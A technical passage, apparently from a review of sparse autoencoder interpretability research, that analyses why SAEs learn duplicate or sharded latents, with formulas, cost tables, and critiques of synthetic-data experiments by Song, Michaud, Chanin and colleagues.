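The squared error falls whenever $z_\ell$ lies between 0 and $2\langle e, d_\ell\rangle$. In the earlier example of a token with three slots, merging the latents that scored 2.7 and 2.6 frees a slot for the one that scored 1.2. If the reconstruction was missing exactly 1.2 of that latent's direction, the squared error falls by 1.44.

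Merging the two latents frees one slot whether or not their decoder directions are similar. The same pressure that removes exact duplicates therefore also merges distinct features that always occur together, such as "animal" and "grey" in the elephant example.

Under an L1 penalty, the two latents contribute 2z before the merger and az after it. Merging perpendicular directions therefore cuts the penalty from 2z to 1.41z, but merging exact duplicates leaves it at 2z, so the penalty does not discourage exact duplicates. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, also note that the L1 loss does not strongly discourage duplicated latents. TopK discourages them more because it counts active latents regardless of their values.

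### When there are slots to spare

That strictness matters only while slots are scarce. Suppose a token contains s features and the dictionary has an accurate latent for each. If k is smaller than s, the reconstruction omits at least one feature, and a freed slot can restore it. If k is larger than s, the SAE can represent every feature and still have room for a copy. The error e is then zero, and by the formula above, filling the freed slot would change the squared error by $z_\ell^2$, which cannot reduce it. A feature of strength 4 might appear as one latent at 4, as two copies at 2 each, or as copies at 3 and 1, with the same loss in each case. Song and colleagues also expect near-duplicates when k exceeds the true number of active features.

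Real tokens differ in how many features they contain, so a single k can be too small for some and too large for others. The pressure to merge a duplicate pair is the average gain from merging it, taken over the tokens on which the pair fires. Duplicates should therefore survive most easily if they fire mainly on tokens that contain few features. BatchTopK can move a spare slot to another token, so the pressure to merge should last until the whole batch has more slots than features. If this reasoning is right, BatchTopK SAEs should contain fewer co-firing duplicates than TopK SAEs with the same k.

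Even with a small k, training may not merge duplicates. Suppose two exact copies each write 2 units of a feature of strength 4. One way to merge them is to shrink the first while growing the second, keeping their total at 4. The reconstruction doesn't change until the first copy drops out of the top k, so the loss has no slope to start the merger. Exact copies also receive the same gradients whenever both are active, so training updates them identically. Near-copies receive slightly different gradients and can separate, but the benefit of freeing a slot doesn't affect those gradients until one latent drops out. This may be why many of the similar-decoder pairs that Zhang and Wang examined still fired on mostly the same tokens.

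### Latents that share a direction but fire apart

If two shards never fire on the same token, they take up at most one of the k slots on any token, so merging them into a single latent frees no slots, however small k is.

Merging can even make the reconstruction worse. A latent's score is a linear function of the activation vector plus a constant, so a merged latent that scores 3 on an input from each context must also score 3 on the input midway between them, even if the feature is absent there. In such cases, separate shards give a lower loss than a merged latent.

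The way training handles dead latents may strengthen this preference. Sharding can lower the number of dead latents without harming reconstruction or sparsity, so Zhang and Wang suggest that objectives with an explicit penalty on dead latents may favour it. TopK's auxiliary loss could plausibly have the same effect, because it trains dead latents on the remaining error. If a colour latent fails to fire in some contexts, the error in those contexts contains the colour direction, and a dead latent can reduce the error by learning to write the same direction.

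The only disadvantage of shards is that the surplus latent could represent a missing feature instead. This disadvantage appears only when whole dictionaries are compared. During training, a latent receives reconstruction gradient only from the tokens on which it is active, and a shard is useful on those tokens. The gradient therefore does not direct the latent towards a feature that occurs on other tokens.

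### The cost in numbers

The two costs need separate formulas. Let q be the share of latents that belong to duplicate groups, and let each group have g members, of which one is worth keeping. Let f be the share of active slots that these latents occupy, and let t be the share of that activity in which the whole group fires together, with only one member firing the rest of the time. Then

$$\text{lost width} = m\,q\Big(1-\frac1g\Big), \qquad \text{lost slots per token} = k\,f\,t\Big(1-\frac1g\Big).$$

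If duplicated latents fire as often as the others, $f = q$. If they fire $h$ times as often, $f = qh/(qh + 1 - q)$.

The table applies these formulas to an SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 20, a configuration that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M. The 10% duplicate rate is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

| Duplicated latents (10% of the dictionary) | Lost latents | Lost slots per token |
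|---|---|---|
| Pairs that always fire together | 819 | 1.0 |
| Pairs that fire together for 30% of their activity | 819 | 0.3 |
| Pairs that never fire together | 819 | 0 |
| Pairs that always fire together, five times as often as other latents | 819 | 3.6 |
| Groups of ten that always fire together | 1,475 | 1.8 |

The first four rows have the same duplicate rate and the same lost width, but the share of slots lost ranges from zero to almost a fifth. A duplicate rate based on decoder cosines therefore gives little information about lost slots without firing data.

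*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports that TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M explained 68.0% of the activation variance at k = 16, 76.0% at k = 32 and 90.4% at k = 128. Each extra slot therefore added about 0.5 percentage points between k = 16 and k = 32, but only 0.15 between k = 32 and k = 128. At the first rate, the pairs in the fourth row would reduce explained variance by about 1.8 points. These SAEs were smaller and each was trained separately for its k, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they show how quickly the incentive to free a slot declines as k grows.

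### When the sparse code is unique

A theorem about sparse dictionaries seems to suggest instead that there is a single correct dictionary without duplicates. Song and colleagues adapt it from a 2015 result by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer and apply it to TopK SAEs.

The theorem rests on the spark condition. A decoder satisfies this condition at sparsity k if two different codes, each with at most k nonzero values, never produce the same output:

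$$W_{dec}\,z = W_{dec}\,z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' .$$

The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, and the condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two k-sparse codes can have up to 2k nonzero values.

Two parallel decoder columns violate the condition at every k. If $d_i = d_j$, a code with a single 1 in position i and a code with a single 1 in position j produce the same vector. The two columns are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2. The condition requires at least 3, even for k = 1. Shards and co-firing duplicates both violate the condition, because it depends only on the decoder and not on which codes the encoder produces.

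Near-duplicates can pass, however. Two columns with a cosine of 0.999 are still linearly independent. A stricter requirement that Song and colleagues also mention, the restricted isometry property, is sensitive to them. It asks for a small δ such that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{dec}z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every k-sparse z. Put 1 in position i and −1 in position j. Then $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is 2 and $\lVert W_{dec}z\rVert^2$ is $2 - 2\cos(d_i,d_j)$, so δ must be at least as large as the cosine. For any k of 2 or more, one pair with a cosine of 0.9 forces δ up to 0.9, which is far from small.

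The theorem itself says that there is a set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

k-sparse codes rich enough to determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting data exactly with k-sparse codes, they contain the same directions up to order and scale. The theorem thus assumes that there are no exact duplicates and does not explain why training would avoid them.

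To fill that gap, Song and colleagues argue that training produces the spark condition. They assume that the SAE reconstructs its training data perfectly and that every k-sparse code is the encoding of some training example. Decoding any code and encoding the result must then return the original code, which they call the round-trip property. The spark condition follows because the encoder gives only one code for each vector, so two codes that decode to the same vector must be equal.

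The implication is correct, but a TopK SAE cannot meet its premises once k is at least 2 and the dictionary has more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. The reason is a short calculation that does not appear in their paper. Take all codes in which only latents i and j are active. For the encoder to return the right value for latent i, it must satisfy

$$\langle w_i,\; z_i d_i + z_j d_j\rangle + \text{constant} = z_i$$

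for all positive $z_i$ and $z_j$. The left side may not depend on $z_j$, so $\langle w_i, d_j\rangle$ must be 0, and $\langle w_i, d_i\rangle$ must be 1. Applied to every pair, this makes $W_{enc}W_{dec}$ the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But the product passes through only n dimensions, so its rank is at most n.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that a single linear layer followed by a nonlinearity cannot recover every k-sparse code from fewer dimensions than there are latents. This is a worst-case result, and the paper notes that it is compatible with earlier proofs that such encoders recover most codes with high probability. Separate TopK runs may therefore agree closely on real data, but the round-trip argument does not explain why.

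Other assumptions fail on real activations too:

- Reconstruction is not exact. The Pythia 70M SAE with k = 32 leaves 24% of the variance unexplained.
- A finite dataset cannot contain every k-sparse code, because the values are continuous. Song and colleagues treat diverse training data as an approximation.
- The set of codes in the theorem is enormous. For m = 16,384 and k = 20 it has about $10^{133}$ members, whereas their SAEs trained on 500 million tokens.
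- No decoder can satisfy the spark condition if k is too large. Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so k cannot exceed 384 on Pythia-160M, but their range of settings goes up to 640.

The size of the set is the least serious of these problems because the theorem states a sufficient number of codes, not a necessary one. In a small synthetic test with 16 latents and k = 3, the formula gives 940,800 codes, but TopK SAEs recovered the true directions well from 50,000 examples.

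### Covering a continuous feature more finely

The spark theorem assumes that the data consist of fixed directions. Continuous features, such as the time of year, break that assumption, and training on them favors adding similar latents. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space, and ask how an SAE should divide its latents among features. They adapt Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks allocate capacity.

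Let feature i occur on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents. The best dictionary solves

$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\ldots}\;\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = m .$$

The loss separates in this way only if each latent serves a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions. The model also requires a sparsity penalty that is a sum of separate terms for each feature. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest latent activations across all features, so the model applies to it only by analogy.

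For a feature that is simply present or absent, the first latent lowers the loss from 1 to a small sparsity penalty λ, and further latents don't lower it any more. The best dictionary of $m$ latents therefore gives one latent to each of the $m$ most common features and contains no duplicates. If feature frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that a wider dictionary can remove falls as $m^{-\alpha}$.

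Under this formula, losing 5% of the latents, as in the table's first row, multiplies that part of the loss by $0.95^{-\alpha}$, an increase of only 2.6% for α = 0.5. The loss is a poor guide here because the missing latents are those for the rarest features, which add little to the average error but may matter to someone looking for them.

For a continuous feature, more latents can keep helping. Suppose its loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. Differentiating shows that one more latent lowers the total loss by about $\beta p\,n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while the first latent for a new on/off feature of frequency p′ lowers it by $p'(1-\lambda)$. The extra latent is the better investment when

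$$\frac{\beta\,p}{n^{1+\beta}} > p'(1-\lambda).$$

Suppose a continuous feature is present on 10% of tokens and already has 1,000 latents, with β = 0.05 and a negligible λ. Adding another latent for this feature lowers the loss more than adding one for any new feature that occurs on fewer than about 3.5 tokens in a million.

Michaud and colleagues solve the case in which every feature has the same β. The best allocation is

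$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If α < β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to m, so a wider dictionary keeps finding new features at a steady rate. If β < α, γ is greater than 1 and the most common features take a fixed share of all latents. The number of features found, F(m), and the loss then scale as

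$$F(m) \propto m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(m) \propto m^{-\beta}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent for F is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide yields only five times as many features.

One continuous feature is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was continuous, all the others were on/off, and α was 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. For β = 0.05, the inequality above gives almost the same number, 2.9 million. About 97% of the latents would represent the continuous feature.

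Whether real SAEs are in this regime depends on α and β, and neither is known. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly latent frequencies fall with rank in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and concluded that α could be about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would give α between −0.43 and −0.26, outside the range that the model allows. The measurement doesn't establish α, because it covers only latents ranked from 100 to 10,000, and absorption and duplication can distort it. Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses exponents from the scaling laws of language models and would put α between 0.07 and 0.34.

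A simple geometric argument suggests which continuous features could be a problem. If one latent at a time covers a surface of dimension D, n latents leave gaps proportional to $n^{-1/D}$. The squared error is proportional to the square of the gap, so β = 2/D. A circular feature such as the time of year has D = 1 and β = 2, well above any of these estimates of α, so it would absorb few latents. With α = 0.5, a feature becomes a problem only when D is greater than 4. In the experiments by Michaud and colleagues, hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions had an even lower β of about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional ones could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

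The same experiments provide the best evidence against heavy duplication of this kind. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in intensity, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned a basis, with one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative, instead of covering the surface finely. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. The nearest-neighbour cosines in Gemma Scope also lack the large cluster near 1 that fine coverage would produce.

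That result may not carry over to TopK, though. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent fires when its score passes a threshold, so a change in intensity can change which latents fire. TopK instead keeps the k latents with the highest scores. With k = 1 and no offset, doubling the activation vector doubles every score and leaves the same latent on top, so a finely divided surface works equally well at every intensity. With a larger k, the neighbours of the best latent score almost as high and may take further slots, so fine coverage can leave fewer slots for other features. How these effects balance is an open question.

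### Why similar directions are hard to encode

Once a dictionary contains similar directions, the encoder has a harder task. Chaudhry and colleagues analyse this for the L1 penalty. With the decoder fixed and the activation centred, the ideal code for an activation x is the solution of a standard regression problem called the LASSO:

$$z^*(x) = \arg\min_z\; \tfrac12\lVert x - W_{dec}z\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

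They ask how far this code can move when x changes slightly. Let $D_A$ contain the decoder directions of the active latents and $D_{rest}$ those of the others. The sensitivity is governed by a quantity called the Hoffman constant, which scales as

$$H \sim \frac{\lVert D_{rest}^{\top}D_A\rVert}{\lambda_{\min}(D_A^{\top}D_A)} .$$

The numerator grows when inactive latents resemble active ones. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the active latents' Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between their directions. For two active latents with decoder cosine c, this matrix has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. The factor $1/\lambda_{\min}$ is 1 for perpendicular directions, 10 at a cosine of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. It is infinite for exact duplicates, because any split of the activity between the two copies fits equally well. Elastic-net SAEs add a squared penalty that makes the solution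 unique, but for exact copies that solution splits the activity equally and keeps both active.

A calculation with two latents shows the instability. Suppose x changes by 0.1 along the difference between the two decoder directions. To match x exactly, one latent's value must rise and the other's must fall by $0.1/\sqrt{2-2c}$, where c is the cosine between the directions. That is 0.07 for perpendicular directions, 0.22 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.99. At 0.99, a small disturbance in the activation looks like a large shift from one latent to the other.

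TopK replaces the LASSO with a hard selection of latents, and near-duplicates make that selection unstable too. If only one slot is available for the pair, which latent is better depends on which side of their midpoint x falls. When their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.99, only 0.5% of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the midpoint. A small change in x can therefore switch the code from one latent to the other while barely changing the reconstruction.

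A one-layer encoder has a further problem, because it must compute every latent's value with a fixed direction. Suppose two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.9 and each uses its decoder direction as its encoder direction. If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the first latent still scores 0.9 and may take a slot. Preventing this requires an encoder that subtracts the second direction:

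$$w_1 = \frac{d_1 - c\,d_2}{1-c^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{d_2 - c\,d_1}{1-c^2}.$$

These two encoder directions have a cosine of −c, so latents whose decoders have a cosine of 0.9 need encoders with a cosine of −0.9 to separate them exactly. This is another reason latents with similar decoders can have very different encoders. The encoders also become longer, at 2.3 times unit length for a decoder cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 times for 0.99, so they amplify any noise along their directions.

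The right subtraction also changes with the context. A latent may need to subtract the contribution of one neighbour on some tokens and a different neighbour on others, and it cannot subtract them all at once when there are more latents than dimensions. Solving the sparse-coding problem separately for each input avoids this difficulty, because the solver can adjust for which latents are active. An SAE is faster but lacks this flexibility. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE's approach as amortised inference and calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap, which can remain even when better sparse codes exist for the same decoder. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) likewise attributes the gap to the encoder's simplicity, since compressed sensing theory guarantees that a full sparse-coding procedure can recover codes that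 a one-layer encoder misses.

Sharding may partly compensate for this limitation. Several latents with the same decoder direction give the SAE several encoder directions for one feature, each suited to a different set of neighbours. If this is a major cause of sharding, an SAE with a more powerful encoder should have fewer shards at the same width and k.

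## Controlled experiments on synthetic data

When two latents in a language-model SAE have similar decoder directions, nobody can check whether the model has one feature there or two. Synthetic data removes this uncertainty because the experimenter chooses the true feature directions. The experimenter adds a few of them together to make each artificial activation vector, then trains an SAE on these vectors. Two latents that have learned the same true feature are duplicates regardless of their cosine similarity.

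### Too many latents or too few

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested surplus width directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of *Position*. They drew random feature directions, activated exactly k of them on each example with normally distributed values, and trained TopK SAEs with the same k. They measured recovery, the average absolute cosine between latents and true features after the best one-to-one matching, and agreement, the PW-MCC between runs.

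With 16 features, 16 latents and k = 3, recovery reached 0.97, so a TopK SAE can find the true features when its width and k are both right. An SAE with an L1 penalty peaked at 0.72 on the same data and then slipped back to 0.63. The next experiments kept k correct, at 8, but made the width wrong:

| True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
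| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Song and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to selection ambiguity, since nothing in the loss determines which features get the spare latents. When they ranked the latents by similarity to their matched features, the similarity stayed high well past the 80th latent, which they interpret as a sign that each feature has many near-duplicates.

A rough calculation, not from their paper, suggests that this explanation is enough. It assumes that each run learns one latent per feature and that its 80 spare latents duplicate features at random. On average, 38 spares in one run can then be paired with a spare for the same feature in the other, so 118 of the 160 pairs share a feature. If each latent has a cosine of 0.95 with its feature and the errors are independent, these pairs have a cosine of about 0.90. The other 42 pairs would need to average only 0.40 to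 bring agreement to 0.77. Unrelated directions can reach that average after optimal matching if the space has few enough dimensions, such as the 20 that Song and colleagues used in related experiments.

The experiment doesn't show which kind of duplicate the SAEs learned, because neither score measures when latents fire. Since k equalled the number of active features, copies that fired together would usually have taken slots from other features. Shards are therefore more likely, but confirming this would require comparing when the latents fire.

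The features take negative values half the time, and a TopK SAE that allows only positive latent values needs two opposite latents to represent each one. Such an SAE would need exactly 160 latents for 80 features, and each opposite pair would look like duplicates when compared by absolute cosine similarity. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof avoids needing these pairs because it selects scores by magnitude and keeps their signs. The experiment demonstrates surplus width only if the trained SAEs did the same.

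The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it seems. Song and colleagues repeated that experiment in 20 dimensions with 100,000 examples and got similar scores, 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement. These scores are only slightly better than chance. With so few dimensions, 80 random directions would have an average cosine of about 0.67 with their best matches among 800 features, and two random dictionaries of 80 would have an agreement of about 0.5. Dividing the 800 features into 100 groups, with only one group active on each example, raised agreement to 0.67 and left recovery unchanged.

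### How common features take latents from rare ones

In these experiments every feature was equally common, so a dictionary had either too many latents for all of them or too few. In language, some concepts are far more common than others, and Song and colleagues asked how an SAE divides its latents in that case. They put 800 features into ten clusters of 80 and made the i-th cluster appear with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. After training SAEs with 80 latents, they counted the latents that matched a feature in each cluster. The count $D_i$ approximately followed

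$$D_i \approx m\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},$$

where $p_i$ is the cluster's probability and m is the number of latents. This β is unrelated to the loss exponent in the model by Michaud and colleagues. It was 1.34 for α = 1 and ranged from 1.26 to 1.46 over the four values of α that they tried. Because β is greater than 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share. For α = 1, the most common cluster supplies 34% of the examples but gets 45% of the latents by this rule, while the rarest supplies 3.4% and gets 2%.

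To relate this to redundancy, Song and colleagues define a local redundancy factor, which divides a cluster's latents by its number of true features d:

$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{d}.$$

A cluster with $R_i$ above 1 has more latents than features and is exposed to selection ambiguity, even if the dictionary as a whole is too narrow. But no cluster had an $R_i$ above 1 in the SAEs used to fit the rule. The most common cluster had about 36 latents for its 80 features, so its $R_i$ was 0.45.

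A wider dictionary could have a local surplus. The table applies the rule with β = 1.34 to 400 latents, which is still only half the number of features. Nobody has tested the rule at this width, so the result is an extrapolation.

| Cluster, by frequency | Share of examples | True features | Latents by the rule | $R_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 80 | 180 | 2.3 |
| 2nd | 17% | 80 | 71 | 0.9 |
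| 3rd | 11% | 80 | 41 | 0.5 |
| 5th | 7% | 80 | 21 | 0.3 |
| 10th | 3% | 80 | 8 | 0.1 |

The most common cluster would have 100 surplus latents, a quarter of the dictionary. The other nine clusters would have 220 latents for their 720 features, so at least 500 features would have no latent of their own.

The first reason to doubt that SAEs would behave this way is the counting method. Song and colleagues assign latents to clusters with the Hungarian algorithm. If it matches each true feature to at most one latent, as in their recovery score, a cluster of 80 features can be assigned at most 80 latents, so $R_i$ cannot exceed 1 however many copies of each feature the SAE has learned. Detecting a surplus would require assigning every latent to its nearest feature and letting several latents share a feature.

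The other reason comes from the model by Michaud and colleagues, in which a second latent for an on/off feature brings no benefit. The common cluster should therefore stop attracting latents once each of its features has one. The rule would then level off at $R_i = 1$, and the remaining latents would go to rarer clusters. However, the model also predicts that all 80 latents of the narrow SAE go to the most common cluster, which actually got fewer than half. It assumes that features do not interfere with one another, which is impossible for 800 features in 20 dimensions, so it is not reliable here either.

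Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters and frequencies modelled loosely on those of words. The more often a latent fired, the more closely it matched its partner in another run. This relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents, clearer with 1,000, and strong with 10,000. They attribute the improvement to local redundancy, arguing that the common clusters had enough latents to learn their features reliably.

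This result and their earlier one, in which spare latents lowered agreement, can both be true. If copies land on features at random, the difference between two runs in a feature's number of copies grows only with the square root of that number, so when a feature has many copies in both runs, most of them can be matched. With 1,000 latents, the extrapolated rule would give roughly 70 to the most common cluster, which has eight features. Agreement between runs might therefore be lower for a mildly redundant dictionary than for a heavily redundant one, which is another reason not to use PW-MCC as a measure of redundancy.

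### Setting k too high or too low

The experiments so far gave the SAE the correct k, which nobody knows for a language model. In an appendix, Song and colleagues kept the width correct, with 40 latents for 40 features, and varied k from 2 to 16 on data with eight active features per example. Recovery was best at k = 8, falling sharply below that value and more gradually above it.

If k is too low, they say, the SAE has to merge features or leave some out. If k is too high, they expect near-duplicate features, which make the result depend more on the starting weights. They recommend erring on the high side, with k about 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated number of active features, and comparing runs at several values of k. Good reconstruction with low agreement suggests that k is too high, and poor reconstruction with high agreement suggests that it is too low.

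The experiment supports the advice only weakly. It measured recovery but did not measure duplication, so the claim that high k produces near-duplicates is an interpretation. The data also had eight dimensions, the same as the number of active features. Any eight linearly independent directions can exactly reproduce every vector in an eight-dimensional space, so at k = 8 the reconstruction error need not be lower for the true features than for others. The peak could reflect the number of dimensions as much as the number of active features. The baseline is also high, since 40 random directions would score about 0.7.

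### Correlated features that share a latent

In Song and colleagues' simplest data, features occur almost independently. Real features are correlated, which can lead an SAE to combine parts of several features in one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the smallest case, with two perpendicular features and a single latent. It used an L1 penalty instead of TopK, but the effect comes from the reconstruction error, which both designs minimize.

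A simplified calculation shows how it works. Let features A and B have the value 1 when present, and let the latent fire exactly when A does. The SAE's offset writes b units of B on every input, and the latent adds another c units when it fires. The squared error on B is smallest if the amount written equals the probability that B is present. On inputs without A, the best offset is therefore b = P(B | not A). On inputs with A, the best total b + c is P(B | A). Subtracting one from the other gives

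$$c = P(B\mid A) - P(B\mid \text{not } A).$$

The latent includes none of B if the features are independent, a positive amount if they tend to occur together, and a negative amount if they tend to exclude each other.

The experiments match this pattern. When B was present on 20% of inputs regardless of A, the latent represented A alone and the offset contained 0.2 units of B. When B occurred only with A, on 20% of the inputs containing A, the formula gives c = 0.2, or 0.24 if the latent's value can rise when both features are present. Chanin and colleagues found a B component about a quarter the size of the A component. When B was less likely when A was present, the latent contained a negative amount of B. They call this mixing "feature hedging" because the latent partly covers a feature that has no latent of its own.

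Adding a second latent eliminated hedging for both positively and negatively correlated features, even though the correlations were unchanged. A strong L1 penalty also prevented hedging between weakly correlated features, because a latent that includes some of B fires slightly more often, which the penalty discourages. It could not prevent hedging between negatively correlated features, because that doesn't make the latent fire more often. TopK has no L1 penalty, which may be why BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs when Chanin and colleagues compared them on language models.

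For that comparison, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and measured how far the old latents shifted along the new ones' directions. As a control, they continued training the original SAE, and they subtracted the shift expected along random directions. If an old latent had partly represented a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that component once the feature has one. In Gemma 2 2B, this shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width they tested.

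A wider dictionary therefore hedges less, but in Song and colleagues' experiments the wider dictionary was the one with duplicates. If common features attract surplus latents, a single SAE could have duplicate latents for common features and also hedge over rare ones.

### Why mixing is least at the true L0

An SAE can also learn the wrong features when too few latents are allowed to be active per input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on data with five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average number of active latents. Training moved the SAE away from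 the solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When they reversed the correlations, these components became negative.

This happens for the same reason as hedging. When a feature is present but gets none of the k active slots, another latent that is active on the same token can reduce the reconstruction error by adding the expected amount of that feature.

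In a larger test, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared an SAE trained at L0 = 5 with one they built from the true features and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the correct dictionary had 4.88. Training at too low an L0 therefore favours the wrong dictionary, so the usual practice of comparing SAEs by their reconstruction at a given L0 could lead researchers to reject one with the right features.

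At L0 = 5 every latent mixed features. At L0 = 18 many latents were still correct, but others mixed features in what the paper calls degenerate solutions. Starting too high was also easier to correct during training. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. As in Song and colleagues' results, setting L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low.

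Song and colleagues report that a high k produces near-duplicate latents, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report latents that mix several features. Song and colleagues' SAE had exactly one latent per feature, so every duplicate would have left a feature without a latent and lowered their recovery score. Mixtures would also have lowered it, so the score doesn't show which occurred. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed mixtures directly by comparing each latent with every true feature, so their description has better support, at least for perpendicular features. Duplicates seem more likely when the dictionary has spare latents as well as spare slots, but neither experiment tested that combination.

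These mixtures also explain why the mean pairwise decoder cosine, $c_{dec}$, was lowest at the true L0. The true features in this data are perpendicular, so a correct dictionary has a mean cosine of zero. If the latents for features 1 and 2 each gain 0.2 units of feature 0, their cosine with each other rises from 0 to 0.04, and their cosine with the latent for feature 0 rises to 0.20. Such changes raise the mean whether L0 is too low or too high, but no pair comes near a duplicate threshold. To reach a cosine of 0.7 this way, two latents would each need 1.5 units of the shared feature for every unit of their own. A wrong L0 should therefore raise the background similarity of a whole dictionary but is an unlikely cause of near-duplicates.

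Real features are not perpendicular, so for a language model the lowest $c_{dec}$ is above zero and might not occur at the best L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked this on SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{dec}$ with sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept in text. $c_{dec}$ was lowest at roughly the L0 where probing worked best. A related measure, based on how strongly decoder directions project onto arbitrary activations, suggested a best L0 of around 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

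If that estimate holds more widely, common settings such as k = 32 give most tokens too few slots. Duplicates that fire together would then waste scarce slots, so they should be rare. Zhang and Wang found that 29.9% of similar-decoder pairs fire on mostly the same tokens. The difficulty of merging duplicates during training would explain these pairs better than spare slots would. But there may be no single correct L0. At L0 = 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that the same setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

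### A larger and more realistic test

All these experiments are small, and each examines only one or two complications. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines several in a standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features' base firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4, and an average of 34 features are active at once. Firings are correlated. In addition, 10,880 of the features form trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

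Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Besides recovery, they measured how well each latent detects its nearest true feature. Precision is how often the feature is present when the latent fires, and recall is how often the latent fires when the feature is present. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect detector.

The best F1 score was about 0.88, whereas simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could extract the information from the activations. Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs had the best features but reconstructed the data poorly. They train nested dictionaries, in which the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs were in the middle on both feature quality and reconstruction, close to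 JumpReLU SAEs.

A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision in all the designs. Sharding would produce low recall with high precision, since each shard detects only part of its feature's occurrences. But absorption also produces this pattern, and the trees in this dataset are likely to cause absorption, so the F1 score cannot distinguish the two.

The benchmark also defines a measure that comes closer to counting duplicates. It finds the nearest true feature for every latent and divides the number of different features found by the number of latents:

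$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\lvert\{\,\text{nearest feature of latent } j : j = 1,\dots,m\,\}\rvert}{m}.$$

If the 4,096 latents had 3,900 different nearest features, uniqueness would be 0.95 and 196 latents would be repeats. Unlike the one-to-one matching behind the capacity rule, this measure allows any number of latents to share a feature. It would still count some latents as repeats that are not simple duplicates, such as a latent for a rare feature that has absorbed a larger amount of the parent feature.

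The most surprising result concerns matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time. They take the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what remains. An exact copy of a chosen latent scores zero in the next round, so two copies never fire together. This encoder is also more powerful than a single linear layer, so it should produce better features if the amortisation-gap argument is right.

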